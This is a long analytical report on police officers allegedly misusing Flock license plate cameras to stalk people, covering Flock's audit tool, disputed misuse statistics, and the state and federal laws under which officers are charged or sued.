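
The police department in Albany, Georgia, audited its use of Flock and on June 25, 2026, asked the Georgia Bureau of Investigation to examine five officers. Agents arrested all five on July 6, when none still worked for the department. The bureau's *GBI Arrests Five Former Albany Police Department Officers for Misuse* (2026) lists 21 counts of misusing plate data, 11 of them against one officer. Each of the five also faces one count of violating the oath of office.

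Two days later, Flock Safety's *Flock's Audit Assistance Surfaces License Plate Reader Misuse in Albany, Georgia* (2026) called this the first publicly confirmed case in which the tool had helped identify misconduct. The bureau's release mentions an internal audit but not Audit Assistance. Flock's statement also refers to its "audit records," which could mean the ordinary log. The tool may well have started the inquiry, but the only evidence for this is Flock's statement.

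The charges also do not establish a motive. The bureau said only that the officers had used the data for "non-law enforcement purposes," so the Albany case is evidence that audits can detect misuse, but not necessarily that they can detect stalking.

#### Bibb County

The evidence from Bibb County, which includes the city of Macon, is stronger on both points. In early August 2026 the sheriff's office confirmed it was looking into "three separate queries" that Flock's auditing algorithm had flagged. It cut off the three deputies' access to Flock, in effect a manual lockout, while its internal affairs unit investigated.

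On August 10, authorities arrested the three deputies, two men and a woman, on charges that included stalking and violating their oaths of office. All three resigned. The sheriff's office said the incidents were separate and that each involved someone the deputy had a personal relationship with at the time. Sheriff David Davis would not give details but told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that "they weren't chasing burglars and robbers" (*3 Georgia sheriff's deputies arrested for stalking, misusing Flock*, 2026).

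The newspaper could not establish whether the people the deputies allegedly followed knew about it. If they didn't, the tool flagged searches that they could not have known to report. The charges remain allegations, and the sheriff's office has not published how many searches each deputy ran or how long the software took to flag them.

#### Savannah and other agencies

Savannah police fired six employees in August 2026. The department said Flock's audit function had alerted it to the misuse, which allegedly included looking up friends and relatives and letting an officer from another agency use the city's cameras. State agents later arrested four former employees, three of them officers, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *4 former Savannah police employees arrested for misusing Flock cameras*.

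Other agencies credited an audit without naming the software. The table comes mainly from Croft (2026), *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool*. The Hall and Coweta entries come from FOX 5 Atlanta's *Hall County Flock audit exposes more unauthorized searches*.

| Agency in Georgia | Reported result, summer 2026 | Who credits Audit Assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Albany police | Five former officers charged | Flock |
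| Bibb County sheriff | Three deputies charged, all resigned | The sheriff |
| Savannah police | Six employees fired | The department and the mayor |
| DeKalb County police | Eight employees suspended, none charged | Nobody by name |
| Conyers police | One supervisor charged over more than 30 uses | Nobody by name |
| Hall County sheriff | Three deputies resigned | Nobody by name |
| Coweta County sheriff | Three employees resigned during a review | Nobody by name |

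Officials or Flock therefore credit the tool with exposing 14 people at three agencies. Asad Zahir, the officer in Shively, Kentucky, whose searches the software flagged in August, brings the total to 15. The tool may have exposed the others too, since Croft writes that its alerts had led to internal investigations in the state. But a sheriff could also have ordered an audit without any alert, after reading about the Albany arrests.

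Within four months of the tool's release, several departments had found misuse that they had apparently overlooked in the log, which Flock had offered for about nine years. An alert can still come months late, as it did in Zahir's case, possibly because his department did not turn the tool on until the summer of 2026.

### A search pattern that a reporter found first

The Sarasota Police Department said it had used Audit Assistance since Flock first offered it. Yet the department learned about officer Cory Waiters from a USA Today reporter, Jack Lemnus, who wrote to its public information office on August 6, 2026. Public records showed that Waiters had searched for one vehicle about 335 times, including 121 times on one day in June. Lemnus told a local television station that Waiters often searched by phone, off duty or in the middle of the night.

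The department put Waiters on leave the next day. On August 19 it fired him and arrested him on felony charges of official misconduct and computer offenses, along with a misdemeanor public records charge. Southworth does not identify the vehicle's owner, so it is unclear whether this was a case of stalking.

The alleged searches combine two of the patterns Flock says its tool is designed to detect. Either the tool failed to flag them, or it flagged them and nobody at the department acted. Sarasota police did not explain which. A lockout would have helped if the department had ignored an alert, but not if the tool had never issued one. The department said the records available through the tool go back only to 2026, and it responded to the case by auditing its Flock use back to December 2020.

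Asked about police misuse, Langley told the magazine that Flock was the first company "to ever shine a light on it." In Sarasota, however, a reporter exposed the misuse by reading public records.

### The argument over whether it works

The ACLU's main objection to Audit Assistance is that nobody independent has evaluated it. Chad Marlow, the group's senior policy counsel, argues that the tool can't be judged by the arrests because nobody knows how many officers are misusing the system. Flock could be catching "95 percent of violators or 5 percent." Isaacs similarly told the Post that departments should not replace human audits with the tool until there is evidence that it does what Flock claims.

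Flock has responded by pointing to the cases. The company said that more misuse was identified after it introduced the tool. Langley told the Post that Flock had "found cops that abused their power" and that he wanted to find all of them.

Flock's evidence shows that the tool catches some officers, and the Bibb County case suggests that it can do so without a victim's complaint. Marlow is right on the question he raises, because a rising number of detected cases could come from an excellent tool or, if no one had looked before, from a poor one.

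An evaluator could measure the tool's accuracy without knowing the true number of misusers. Several departments have already confirmed which of their officers' searches were improper, so the evaluator could run the tool on those departments' old search logs and count how many known misusers and how many other officers it flags. This would give a measured estimate in place of a guess, though it would probably overstate the share of misusers the tool catches, because the test could not count officers who escaped every earlier check as misusers.

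In 2026 Flock hired an outside firm, Bishop Fox, and that September it published findings from the firm on how well Flock's products resist hackers. The firm did not test whether Audit Assistance finds dishonest officers.

### Why most alerts can be false even if the tool is good

The following example is invented, and its numbers are not estimates of Flock's performance or of how many officers misuse the system.

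A large agency has 1,000 Flock users, of whom 2 are misusing it. Its detection tool flags 90% of misusers and 1% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misusers | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Other users | 10.0 | 988.0 | 998 |
| All users | 11.8 | 988.2 | 1,000 |

The administrator receives about 12 alerts, about 2 of which correctly identify a misuser. The tool wrongly flags only 1% of honest officers, but there are 499 honest officers for each misuser, so false alarms outnumber correct alerts by more than five to one. If the tool flagged 2% of honest officers, there would be about 22 alerts, but still only about 2 would be correct.

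The tool is still worth using. Reviewing 12 flagged officers is far less work than reading every search by 1,000, and it would usually expose both misusers. But an alert justifies a review without proving guilt, and an administrator who has just cleared ten honest officers may be tempted to clear the eleventh without opening the file.

Case codes help administrators dismiss the ten false alarms faster, because an honest officer can usually explain an alert by pointing to a case file that mentions the car. This leaves more time for the other two alerts.

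A lockout makes false alarms more harmful. In the example, it would suspend about ten officers who had done nothing wrong, possibly including the detective who was up all night looking for a missing teenager. Langley's announcement sets no time limit for the administrator's review, and the emergency bypass it describes applies to case codes. Unless an agency had someone available at night to restore access, lockouts would slow down the urgent work that makes the system valuable to police. Flock can reduce this harm by locking out only the most extreme users, but it would then stop fewer misusers.

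### How the controls compare with the known cases

Many of the officers described earlier, including Josue Ayala in Milwaukee and allegedly Thompson in Indiana, searched the same plate so often that a tool of this kind should flag the searches. A working alert and lockout might have stopped them within days or weeks. A required case code would also have made Ayala name a case for each search instead of typing "investigation."

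The controls would probably have been less effective against Cristian Morales in Menasha, Wisconsin, who ran only a few searches. The better safeguard here is a supervisor who checks whether a search was connected to a case.

Since the beginning of August 2026, Flock has required multi-factor authentication, which typically means entering a password and then a code sent to the user's phone. This makes it harder to use a colleague's account without the colleague knowing.

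None of the controls in the August announcement closes a user's account when they leave an agency, so the agency still has to do it. A former employee of the Effingham County Sheriff's Office in Georgia allegedly used its Flock system more than 60 times in three weeks while working as an investigator for the district attorney. He faces charges that include stalking and computer invasion of privacy.

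The controls may also deter officers who never trigger an alert. Atstupenas argues that officers hold back because they are certain someone will review their searches, not because the penalties are severe. For years officers could see that Flock logged their searches and that nothing happened as a result. Publicized arrests like those in Georgia may lead officers to expect consequences, though nobody has measured the effect.

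### How far the rollout had got

In August 2026, the latest month for which a figure is available, about a third of Flock's 7,000 police agencies had turned on Audit Assistance, according to the Post. That left more than 4,600 agencies to adopt it in the four and a half months before the end-of-year deadline. The announcement on Flock's website still gave that deadline in mid-November, so in early December an agency could be searching without automatic checks or compulsory case codes.

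Multi-factor authentication was already compulsory. TechSpot's *Flock is finally requiring police to have a real reason* (2026) reported in September that officers had "until recently" explained their searches in an open text field. Flock had also cut its default retention period to seven days, although existing customers keep the periods they had.

EFF's *Too Little, Too Late* (2026) quotes Langley as agreeing with civil liberties groups that police should need a case number: "They're right. I think it should be required." EFF replied that it actually wants police to get a warrant, and that nothing would stop Flock from dropping the new rules if police customers left for a competitor.

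Some cities that canceled their Flock contracts have signed with its rival Axon, CNN reported, but public anger over the cameras has so far pushed Flock to tighten its rules rather than loosen them. Those rules bind only Flock's customers, and several of the officers accused of stalking used other companies' plate readers. Langley told CNN that he would like states to require audits and misuse detection for all the technology police use.

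## How common the misuse is

In June 2026, Flock said it knew of 15 incidents of abuse. In a statement to 404 Media, quoted in Slashdot's *Cops Keep Getting Arrested for Using Flock's Cameras to Stalk People*, it compared them with its 140,000 monthly active users and called such cases "rare." By November 22, the Institute for Justice (IJ) had listed 92 officers and other agency employees accused of using plate readers to stalk a romantic interest, including 86 listed under Flock.

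### What each count includes

The published counts differ partly because they measure different things. According to Techdirt, IJ's first tally had 14 stalking cases, all with sustained allegations or criminal charges. The tally had grown to 18 by June and to at least 22 by July, when Malwarebytes' *The backlash against Flock cameras is spreading* (2026) cited it. The Washington Post's count, also published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, covers officers accused of any unauthorized use.

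On August 12, the Institute for Justice launched a wider database that also covers camera errors and improper data sharing. It had more than 140 examples at launch (Institute for Justice, *Public Interest Law Firm Releases New Page Tracking License Plate Reader Abuse*, 2026) and 170 two weeks later (Jarrett, *Database Shows Abuse of License Plate Readers; Police Defend Their Use*, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Count | Who counted | What the count covers |
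|---|---|---|---|
| April | 14 | IJ | Alleged stalking of a romantic interest, any make of plate reader, since 2021 |
| June | 18 | IJ | The same |
| June | 20 | ALPR Abuse Library | "Stalking/targeting" |
| June | 15 | Flock | Any abuse of Flock that the company knew of |
| July | At least 22 | IJ | Alleged stalking of a romantic interest |
| Early August | At least 50 | The Washington Post | Officers charged with or accused of any unauthorized use; 46 cases involved Flock, and 26 a partner, former partner or other romantic interest |
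| August 12 | More than 140 | IJ | All kinds of plate reader abuse and error |
| August 26 | 170 | IJ | The same |
| Early September | 197 | IJ | The same |
| Mid-October | 279 | IJ | The same |
| November 22 | 92 | IJ | Alleged stalking of a romantic interest |

The Post's figure of 26 is a minimum, because police and prosecutors had not named the alleged targets in some of the other cases.

The 279 incidents in October do not represent 279 officers. The Institute for Justice sorts them by type.

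| Type | Incidents | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Stalking | 82 | Tracking a current, former or hoped-for partner, a romantic rival or a relative |
| Non-law-enforcement use | 131 | Personal or unspecified misuse |
| Error | 36 | Misread plates and misinterpreted data |
| Other misuse | 28 | Policy violations, unauthorized sharing and the rest |
| No type given | 2 | Both concern an officer's own searches |

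One "error" entry covers 1,427 alerts that police in Roseville, California, received over two years, 71% of them from misread plates. One "other misuse" entry covers hundreds of protest-related searches by agencies across the country. Without those two categories, 215 incidents of alleged personal misuse remain, nearly all about one person each.

The count of stalking cases among the 215 depends on what police departments disclose. In early September, the Institute for Justice's database listed three Savannah employees under non-law-enforcement use. By mid-October, the institute had moved all three to stalking because their alleged targets had become known. One officer allegedly searched 400 times for his ex-girlfriend and another person, a second searched more than 400 times for a romantic rival, and a civilian employee searched for the father of her child.

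More of the 131 may turn out to be stalking. They include an officer in East Cleveland, Ohio, who allegedly located someone with whom she had a "personal relationship," but also a deputy in Tift County, Georgia, who searched for himself, and an officer in Palos Park, Illinois, accused of looking up his own cars. The October figure of 82 is therefore probably too low a count of the stalking cases police had uncovered by then, and 215 is certainly too high.

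### Why 15 in 140,000 is not a rate

Flock's comparison works out to about 1.1 incidents per 10,000 users. The same division gives very different answers with later counts.

| Count | Per 10,000 of Flock's 140,000 users |
|---|---|
| Flock's 15 incidents, June | 1.1 |
| The Post's 46 Flock cases, August | 3.3 |
| IJ's 86 stalking cases labeled Flock, November | 6.1 |
| IJ's 215 incidents of personal misuse, October (a few involve other or unnamed systems) | 15 |

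The last figure is 14 times the first. Most of the increase must come from broader definitions and the discovery of older misuse, because officers did not become 14 times more likely to misuse Flock between June and October.

When Flock said in June 2026 that it knew of 15 incidents, at least three times as many officers had allegedly already used its system to stalk someone. IJ's November tally lists 92 stalking cases, of which 54 are dated before June 2026, and about 48 of those 54 involved Flock. IJ dates each case from when the misuse began or, if that is unknown, from when it became public.

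These rates also divide several years of cases by a single month's users. Officers retire, change jobs and lose access, and the company has grown, so many more than 140,000 people have probably had a login at some point. Flock Safety's *What Happens if a Law Enforcement Officer Misuses the Flock System?* (2026) gives two figures, more than 140,000 monthly active users and "hundreds of thousands of authorized users." With 300,000 users, for example, the Post's 46 cases would come to 1.5 per 10,000 instead of 3.3. An annual rate would be lower still.

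Undetected misuse has the opposite effect and could easily outweigh this. If departments had found one misuser in ten, the true rate would be ten times the calculated one. Nobody knows what proportion they found. IJ calls its tally "almost certainly an undercount," and 404 Media says the known cases are largely those serious enough to get an officer fired or arrested. IJ's database also leaves out plate readers mounted on police cars.

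Even an accurate rate of misuse per user would understate the danger to people who have just left an officer, because most officers are not going through a hostile separation in a given year. No published count measures how often officers search for a partner who has just left them.

Misuse looks even rarer when counted by search instead of by user. Atlanta's police department audited 115,578 Flock searches from 2026 and flagged about 79, or 0.07%, for further review (Abusaid, *Flock audit finds dozens of questionable searches by Atlanta police officers*, September 2026). The city stressed that a flagged search was not necessarily a violation, and the police chief expected the follow-up investigation to take up to 60 days.

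Anywhere from one to 79 officers could have made the 79 searches. Josue Ayala's 179 searches in Milwaukee would have made up only about 0.15% of a log that size, even though he searched for his girlfriend's car about twice a day.

### What audits of whole agencies found

An agency that reviews all its users can in principle calculate the share it caught misusing the cameras. Several agencies have published the number of people they caught, but their announcements and the news coverage leave out the number they checked.

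A reader can still calculate how large each agency would have to be for its result to match Flock's figure of 1.1 per 10,000.

| Agency | People accused | Stalking cases, according to IJ | How the review began | Users needed to match Flock's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albany police, Georgia | 5 | 0 | Audit, then arrests by state agents | 47,000 |
| DeKalb County police, Georgia | 8 | 0 | Audit, which the county says it conducts regularly | 75,000 |
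| Hall County sheriff, Georgia | 7 | 0 | Agency-wide audit, still running in September | 65,000 |
| Indianapolis police | 5 | 5 | Department found signs of misuse | 47,000 |
| Savannah police, Georgia | 6 | 3 | Alert from Flock's software | 56,000 |

None of these agencies is nearly that large. The New York Police Department, the biggest in the country, has fewer than 47,000 officers. If an agency had 500 users and caught five of them misusing the cameras, the rate would be 1%, or 100 per 10,000.

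These five agencies are not a representative sample of American police, though. They made the news because they found misuse, and agencies that audit their logs and find none have little reason to announce it. At least two of the five, Indianapolis and Savannah, investigated because they already suspected misuse. The totals also mix different kinds of conduct. One of Hall County's seven was a jail deputy who had asked a colleague to run searches for her, and another had used Flock twice for personal reasons, according to FOX 5 Atlanta.

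The results show that 1.1 per 10,000 was far too low for some agencies and that misuse can recur within one office. Croft reported that in July 2026 the sheriff's office in Habersham County, Georgia, announced the arrest of a deputy over what it called "an isolated incident" involving someone he was in a relationship with. In August, after an internal audit, the office fired a second deputy over similar allegations.

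### Why Georgia has so many cases

As of August 26, Georgia accounted for about a third of the incidents in IJ's database (57 of 170), although only about 3% of Americans live there. Jarrett attributes this to Georgia agencies being among the first to adopt plate readers and notes that Flock is based in Atlanta. Christopher Ingraham, an investigative reporter at IJ, told Jarrett he believed Flock had released its audit tool in Georgia first.

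Ingraham said he was inferring this from the data, and police in Virginia had tested the tool before its general release. Georgia agencies may have turned it on sooner, or audited their logs after reading about arrests in neighboring counties. Georgia law also makes misuse of plate data a crime in itself, so an audit there can easily lead to an arrest that newspapers report.

The errors in the database are one way to test these explanations. If Georgia stood out only because it had more cameras and had used them longer, it should also have more than its share of drivers stopped because of a misread plate. By mid-October, Georgia had 85 of the 279 incidents, but they were very unevenly spread.

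| Incidents, mid-October 2026 | Georgia | Whole country | Georgia's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and reading errors | 2 | 36 | 6% |
| All other incidents | 83 | 243 | 34% |

An audit of officers' searches would not normally reveal a misread plate, so the gap suggests that Georgia stands out because of how its police behave or how often they get caught, rather than how many cameras it has. This evidence is only suggestive, because thirty-six errors are a small sample and many become known only when a driver complains or sues.

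The difference between Georgia and elsewhere is more likely due to how often officers are caught than to how often they misuse the system. There is no obvious reason why officers in Georgia would be ten times as likely to misuse it. A Cherokee County deputy allegedly misused Flock from October 2023 to December 2025, and a Polk County officer allegedly did so in 2024 and 2025. The misuse was in the logs throughout, but authorities arrested both only in 2026.

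If every state had uncovered personal misuse at Georgia's rate per resident, the database would contain about 2,500 such cases instead of 215. That estimate is probably too high, since Georgia's early start suggests that it has more Flock users per resident than most states. But it gives an idea of how many cases might remain in logs that nobody has checked.

### The argument over the word "rare"

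Flock and its critics agree that some officers will misuse the system. Flock's Garrett Langley told the Post that misuse was inevitable because "humans make bad decisions," and EFF's Eva Galperin also called it "inevitable." The two sides disagree about how common misuse is and whether Flock has done enough to prevent it.

Flock Safety argues that "publicly reported cases" are rare after more than eight years of use across more than 6,000 agencies. It says the overwhelming majority of searches are lawful, and that people who abuse their position without the technology are less likely to get caught. In its June statement, the company said all 15 incidents had surfaced because of the platform's accountability features.

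The first claim is true as worded, since even 215 reported cases would be only 0.15% of 140,000 users. But it covers only reported cases, and in June Flock dropped that qualification and called the abuse itself rare. Flock is right that its logs give investigators unusually good evidence, but in many of the early cases investigators checked the logs only after a victim had complained.

Galperin replies that Flock had already claimed to have oversight and guardrails, "and we still see these kinds of abuses." IJ suggests that the known incidents "may be just the tip of the iceberg," because officers enter such vague reasons for their searches that nobody could check them all. IJ senior attorney Robert Frommer says even a good audit catches officers only "after the fact, when the damage has already been done."

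IJ hasn't measured the full extent of the misuse either. Its counts are a minimum, and its lawyers have a reason to emphasize cases that may have gone uncounted. Still, the agency audits and the Georgia figures both suggest that misuse is considerably more common than one to three users in 10,000. Neither supports a fired Florida officer's claim that nearly everyone in his department did it.

Langley also argues that the benefits justify the risk. In an April 2026 talk, he cited more than a million criminal investigations that Flock says it helped with in the previous year, and called the misuse "a trade-off that I can make." Ingraham questions the benefits too, because nobody knows how many of those crimes police would have solved without the cameras. The people harmed by the misuse, such as the women whose cars officers tracked, did not choose the trade-off.

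### Misuse of older police databases

Flock points out that officers have also misused criminal justice databases and driver records, which can contain more sensitive information than plate data. The best-known evidence comes from a 2016 Associated Press investigation, published the year before Flock was founded. The AP requested disciplinary records from state agencies and large police departments. It found more than 325 cases between 2013 and 2015 in which an employee who had misused a confidential database resigned or was fired or suspended, and more than 250 that ended in a reprimand or other lesser discipline. Some of the officers had looked up romantic partners.

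Those figures come to more than 190 disciplinary cases a year, from incomplete records. They support Flock's point that the problem did not begin with its cameras, but they make it harder to believe that only 15 people had misused a newer system with 140,000 users. A driver record gives an officer an address that may be out of date, while a plate search can show where the person drove that morning, so an officer with the same motive has more reason to search again.

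### What a random audit would have to measure

A reliable estimate would require auditors who don't work for Flock or the agencies under review. They would pick users at random from many agencies, including those with no suspected misuse and those that haven't turned on Audit Assistance. They should sample users rather than searches, for the reason the Atlanta figures illustrate.

For each user, the auditors would group all searches over a fixed period, such as a year, by plate. They would compare the plates with case files and check whether any belonged to the user's partner, former partners, relatives or colleagues. The result would be the share of users with at least one confirmed personal search. Auditors would need to report stalking separately from idle curiosity and from legitimate searches with missing paperwork, and publish the number of users checked even if they found no misuse.

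The sample would have to be fairly large. Suppose auditors check 3,000 users and would recognize any misuse they saw.

| True share of users misusing the system | Misusers expected among 3,000 | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 per 10,000 | 0.3 | 72% |
| 3.3 per 10,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 10 per 10,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 100 per 10,000 | 30 | Almost zero |

If the auditors found no misusers, they could be fairly confident that the true rate was below 10 per 10,000, but they could not confirm Flock's figure of 1.1 per 10,000. To do that, they would need to check about 28,000 users, a fifth of everyone on the system, and find no misuse. If they found 30 misusers among 3,000 users, the estimated rate would be about 100 per 10,000, and it would be much harder to argue that misuse is rare. Because misuse may cluster in badly supervised departments, sampling ten users from each of 300 agencies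 would be more informative than sampling 3,000 from a few large ones.

Auditors who checked only the search logs would still miss some officers. They would also need to check the event logs, to catch officers who rely on hot list alerts, and interview staff about shared passwords and searches run as favors.

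## Which laws apply and how officers were punished

Congress has created no legal framework specifically for police use of plate readers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislation and Oversight of Law Enforcement Use* (2026), and most states don't treat misuse as a separate crime. In those states, prosecutors have to charge officers under older laws on computer access, official misconduct and stalking.

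Many of the accused officers have faced no charge. In the November 2026 version of the Institute for Justice's stalking tally, about 57 of the 92 entries include an arrest, a charge or a similar step. The other 35 include none, though six mention a criminal referral, a criminal investigation or possible charges. These entries don't support the institute's statement that nearly all the officers on the tally "were criminally charged."

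### The charges available to prosecutors

The exact wording differs by state, but the charges fall into four main groups.

| Charge | What prosecutors generally have to prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Plate reader misuse | The officer knowingly sought plate data for something other than police work | Few states have this offense |
| Unauthorized computer access | The officer used a computer without permission or beyond it | The officer had a valid login |
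| Official misconduct | The officer knowingly abused or exceeded the powers of the job | Some states also require another crime |
| Stalking | The officer repeatedly targeted someone, causing fear or serious distress | The victim may not have known |

Stalking best describes the harm. Georgia's stalking law covers placing someone under surveillance without consent, but prosecutors must also show that the accused meant to harass and intimidate, and that the victim reasonably feared for their safety. A victim who doesn't know about a search isn't frightened by it. When an officer texts a former partner about her movements, the texts provide much of the evidence of intent and fear. Even so, Jarmarus Brown is known to have entered a plea only to the computer charge against him, not to stalking.

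Official misconduct doesn't depend on what the victim knew. In Wisconsin it is a felony, but an attempt is a misdemeanor, which explains why Josue Ayala pleaded guilty to attempted misconduct even though he had completed 179 searches. In Indiana, the offense usually requires that a public servant commit another crime while performing official duties, which is probably why prosecutors there have paired misconduct charges with fraud charges.

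Officers aren't always charged under the most specific law. North Carolina has criminal penalties for misusing plate data, but police in Mooresville charged officer Elizabeth Snowman with accessing computers, according to ABC News' *Officer allegedly used Flock license plate cameras to track boyfriend's ex-wife* (2026). She allegedly ran 31 searches and listed motor vehicle infractions as the reason for most of them.

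### Georgia's plate reader offense

Georgia's statute, as published by Justia, applies to anyone who "knowingly requests, uses, obtains, or attempts to obtain" a police agency's plate data "for any purpose other than for a law enforcement purpose." It also covers requests made under false pretenses. The offense is a "misdemeanor of a high and aggravated nature," which carries up to 12 months in jail and a $5,000 fine.

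This removes the main obstacles in the table. A valid login is no defense, and prosecutors don't have to show that the victim knew about the search or felt afraid. Because the law covers attempts, an officer can break it even if the cameras never recorded the car. The Georgia Department of Law (2018) described the offense in a legal opinion more than seven years before the arrests in Albany and Savannah.

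Police officers in Georgia can also face a felony charge of violating their oath of office, punishable by one to five years in prison. For the officers arrested in Albany and Savannah, that single count is more serious than any of the plate data counts. A civilian employee in Savannah faces two plate data counts but no oath charge.

Officers aren't always prosecuted, even when the offense is clear. DeKalb County suspended five officers for searching Flock "without a legitimate law enforcement purpose," according to the Institute for Justice. That phrase is close to the wording of the crime, but none of the five had been charged when the suspensions became public.

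### How many states have such laws

Besides the thirteen states that require audits, New York University's Policing Project found at least eight that have made misuse of plate readers a crime, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in August 2026. *Automatic License Plate Recognition Systems*, a 2025 survey by the Legislative Analysis and Public Policy Association, also lists eight states with criminal penalties: Arkansas, Georgia, Idaho, Maine, Maryland, North Carolina, Utah and Virginia. Idaho may not belong on that list, because its attorney general says misuse there is not a crime in itself.

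The gap between the two counts is larger for audit laws. The earlier survey found only seven states that required audits as of September 2025, and only Alabama and Minnesota required an outside body to conduct them. Newer laws may explain part of the gap, and the researchers may also have defined an audit requirement differently.

At least four states passed plate reader laws in 2026. The New York University counts may already include these four laws, since all of them had passed when the counts appeared in August.

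| State | In force | What the law does |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon | March 31, 2026 | Requires police to log the purpose of a search and any agency they ran it for |
| Washington | 2026 | Adds safeguards after federal border agents gained access to local systems |
| New Mexico | July 2026 | Restricts how agencies share plate data |
| Connecticut | October 1, 2026 | Restricts how police and other public agencies use the systems and their data |

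The table is based on Jefferson Public Radio (2026), Spokane Public Radio's *Washington adds safeguards for Flock cameras* (2026), the Albuquerque Journal's *Governor signs into law bill restricting sharing of license plate camera data*, and Chen's *Automated License Plate Reader System Data Privacy Requirements and Breach Notification Laws* (2026).

Much of this legislation responded to worries about immigration enforcement and abortion investigations, but some of it is also relevant to stalking. Oregon's log could expose searches that an officer runs as a favor for someone at another agency. A committee version of New Mexico's bill required agencies to report each year how many searches they ran and how many unauthorized uses they found. Few agencies anywhere publish both numbers.

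More laws may follow. In Pennsylvania, one of three bills proposed in August would increase penalties for unauthorized access to plate data, according to News From The States' *Bipartisan legislative proposals would limit the use of Flock cameras in Pa* (2026). A Wyoming legislative committee sponsored a bill to strictly regulate the cameras, Hall reported on December 2 in *Lawmakers aim to protect privacy, limit license plate readers like Flock cameras* (2026).

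### Why Idaho did not charge its sheriff

Idaho forbids personal use of plate reader data but doesn't clearly make it a crime. Under the statute (Idaho Legislature, 2025), a person who misuses the data faces discipline, administrative penalties and "criminal prosecution, if applicable," but the statute doesn't specify which crime would apply.

The office of Attorney General Raúl Labrador has given two reasons for not charging George Oppedyk, the Jerome County sheriff who searched for his wife's car more than 700 times. In a letter of February 11, 2026, quoted by East Idaho News, the office gave the first, that it lacked the evidence to prove a crime beyond a reasonable doubt. It cited Oppedyk's "stated purpose" of testing the system.

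The second reason was Idaho law. Labrador told the Post that his office had no authority to prosecute Oppedyk because misuse of a plate reader is not a "standalone crime" in the state. He called this a "gap in the law" and said he was working with state legislators to close it.

The second reason is more convincing. A jury might have agreed with the police chief in neighboring Twin Falls, who said he could find no legitimate reason to test the system by running one plate so many times. But stronger evidence would have made no difference if misuse was not a crime.

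A law like Georgia's would have let prosecutors put Oppedyk's explanation to a jury, though he might still have won. Georgia's definition of a law enforcement purpose can be read to include any "activity initiated by a law enforcement agency," and a sheriff could argue that a camera test counts as such an activity.

The attorney general's office also said it had no power over policy violations. When Oppedyk announced his retirement, the county commissioners said he would keep working with the office until August 7 to help with the transition. Gary Taylor, who reported the searches and later became sheriff, asked the Post what would deter others if Oppedyk faced no consequences.

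### Why the federal computer crime law rarely fits

In 2021, the Supreme Court made it harder for federal prosecutors to step in where state law falls short. It narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in a case about another Georgia officer who looked up a license plate. The 1986 act is the main federal law against hacking and carries penalties of up to ten years in prison.

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, asked Andrew Albo for a personal loan. Albo secretly recorded the request and gave the recording to the local sheriff's office, and the FBI set up a sting. Albo offered Van Buren about $5,000 to look up the plate of a woman he said he had met at a strip club, supposedly to check that she wasn't an undercover officer. Van Buren ran the plate through a state police database from his patrol car, using his own valid login. A jury convicted him of a felony, and the judge sentenced him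 to 18 months in prison.

The act punishes anyone who "exceeds authorized access" to a computer. It defines this as using permitted access to obtain information that the person "is not entitled so to obtain." The government argued that Van Buren was not entitled to the record because his department allowed searches only for police work.

The Supreme Court rejected that argument 6 to 3, according to SCOTUSblog. In *Van Buren v. United States*, Barrett (2021) concluded for the majority that "so" refers only to the method of obtaining the information, which is through a computer the person may use. The officer's motive therefore doesn't matter. Barrett called the test "gates-up-or-down." An employee who may open Folder Y but not Folder X violates the act by taking a file from Folder X, but not by taking one from Folder Y for a forbidden reason. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that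 people are "entitled" to information only when they have proper grounds for obtaining it.

Under federal computer fraud law, an officer with a working Flock login has authorized access to every plate in the system. Breaking a department rule against personal searches does not change that, and breaking Flock's contract terms probably doesn't either. Federal prosecutors might have a better case against someone who no longer had permission to use the system, such as the former Michigan deputy who allegedly used Flock after leaving the sheriff's office. An officer who borrowed a colleague's login would be a harder case, especially if the officer could have run the same search under their own name.

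The decision interprets only the federal act, so states can still punish officers for searching with an improper motive, as Georgia does.

### What victims can sue for

The federal computer law lets some people sue for "damage" or "loss," but Barrett noted that both terms focus on technological harm, such as corrupted files. An officer who looks up a former partner's car does not damage the database, so the former partner would struggle to bring a claim under that law.

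The Driver's Privacy Protection Act of 1994 is more useful to victims, but it covers only part of what these officers did. It forbids obtaining personal information from state motor vehicle records for a purpose the act doesn't allow. Victims can sue, and a court can award them at least $2,500 in damages. Police may use the records for their work, but not to find a former girlfriend's new address. In 2012, several Minnesota cities agreed to pay a former police officer more than $1 million in total after other officers looked up her driver's license record hundreds of times.

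A Flock sighting comes from a roadside camera, not a motor vehicle department, so a plate search alone probably falls outside the federal Driver's Privacy Protection Act. An officer who then looks up the car's owner in a state database may violate it. In Fort Pierce, Florida, investigators also checked for searches by Joseph Crutchfield in other databases, including DAVID, the state's driver and vehicle database, according to WQCS. Any DAVID searches he made could matter more in a federal privacy lawsuit than his Flock searches.

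Misusing plate readers can also bring civil penalties in Arkansas, California, Idaho and Nebraska, according to the Legislative Analysis and Public Policy Association. California allows people harmed by unauthorized use of plate data to sue whoever knowingly caused the harm. Oregon's new law also lets people sue, but *A new Oregon law regulates police use of license plate readers* (Nanguneri, 2026) describes a right to sue private companies that sell or misuse the data, which may not help someone whose stalker was a police officer.

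Senators Bernie Sanders and Jeff Merkley and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in October 2026 that would let people sue the federal government over plate readers that violate their rights (Smalley, 2026, *Bipartisan backlash to ALPRs grows as two high-profile bills are introduced*). Most of the accused officers worked for cities and counties, so this right to sue would not apply to the officers' employers.

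The women in the best-documented cases mainly sought restraining orders and filed police complaints. A restraining order can come sooner than a conviction, but it doesn't compensate the victim.

### How searches turn into counts

Prosecutors can charge each search separately, group searches together or treat months of tracking as one offense, so officers have faced very different numbers of charges for similar conduct.

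| Officer | Searches alleged or admitted | Counts | Searches per count |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Heneghan, Greenfield, Indiana | More than 6,000 | More than 400 felonies | About 15 |
| Joseph Crutchfield, Fort Pierce, Florida | 382 | 4 felonies | About 96 |
| Zachary Klein, Lufkin, Texas | More than 10,000 | 100 felonies | About 100 |
| Josue Ayala, Milwaukee, Wisconsin | 179 | 1 misdemeanor | 179 |
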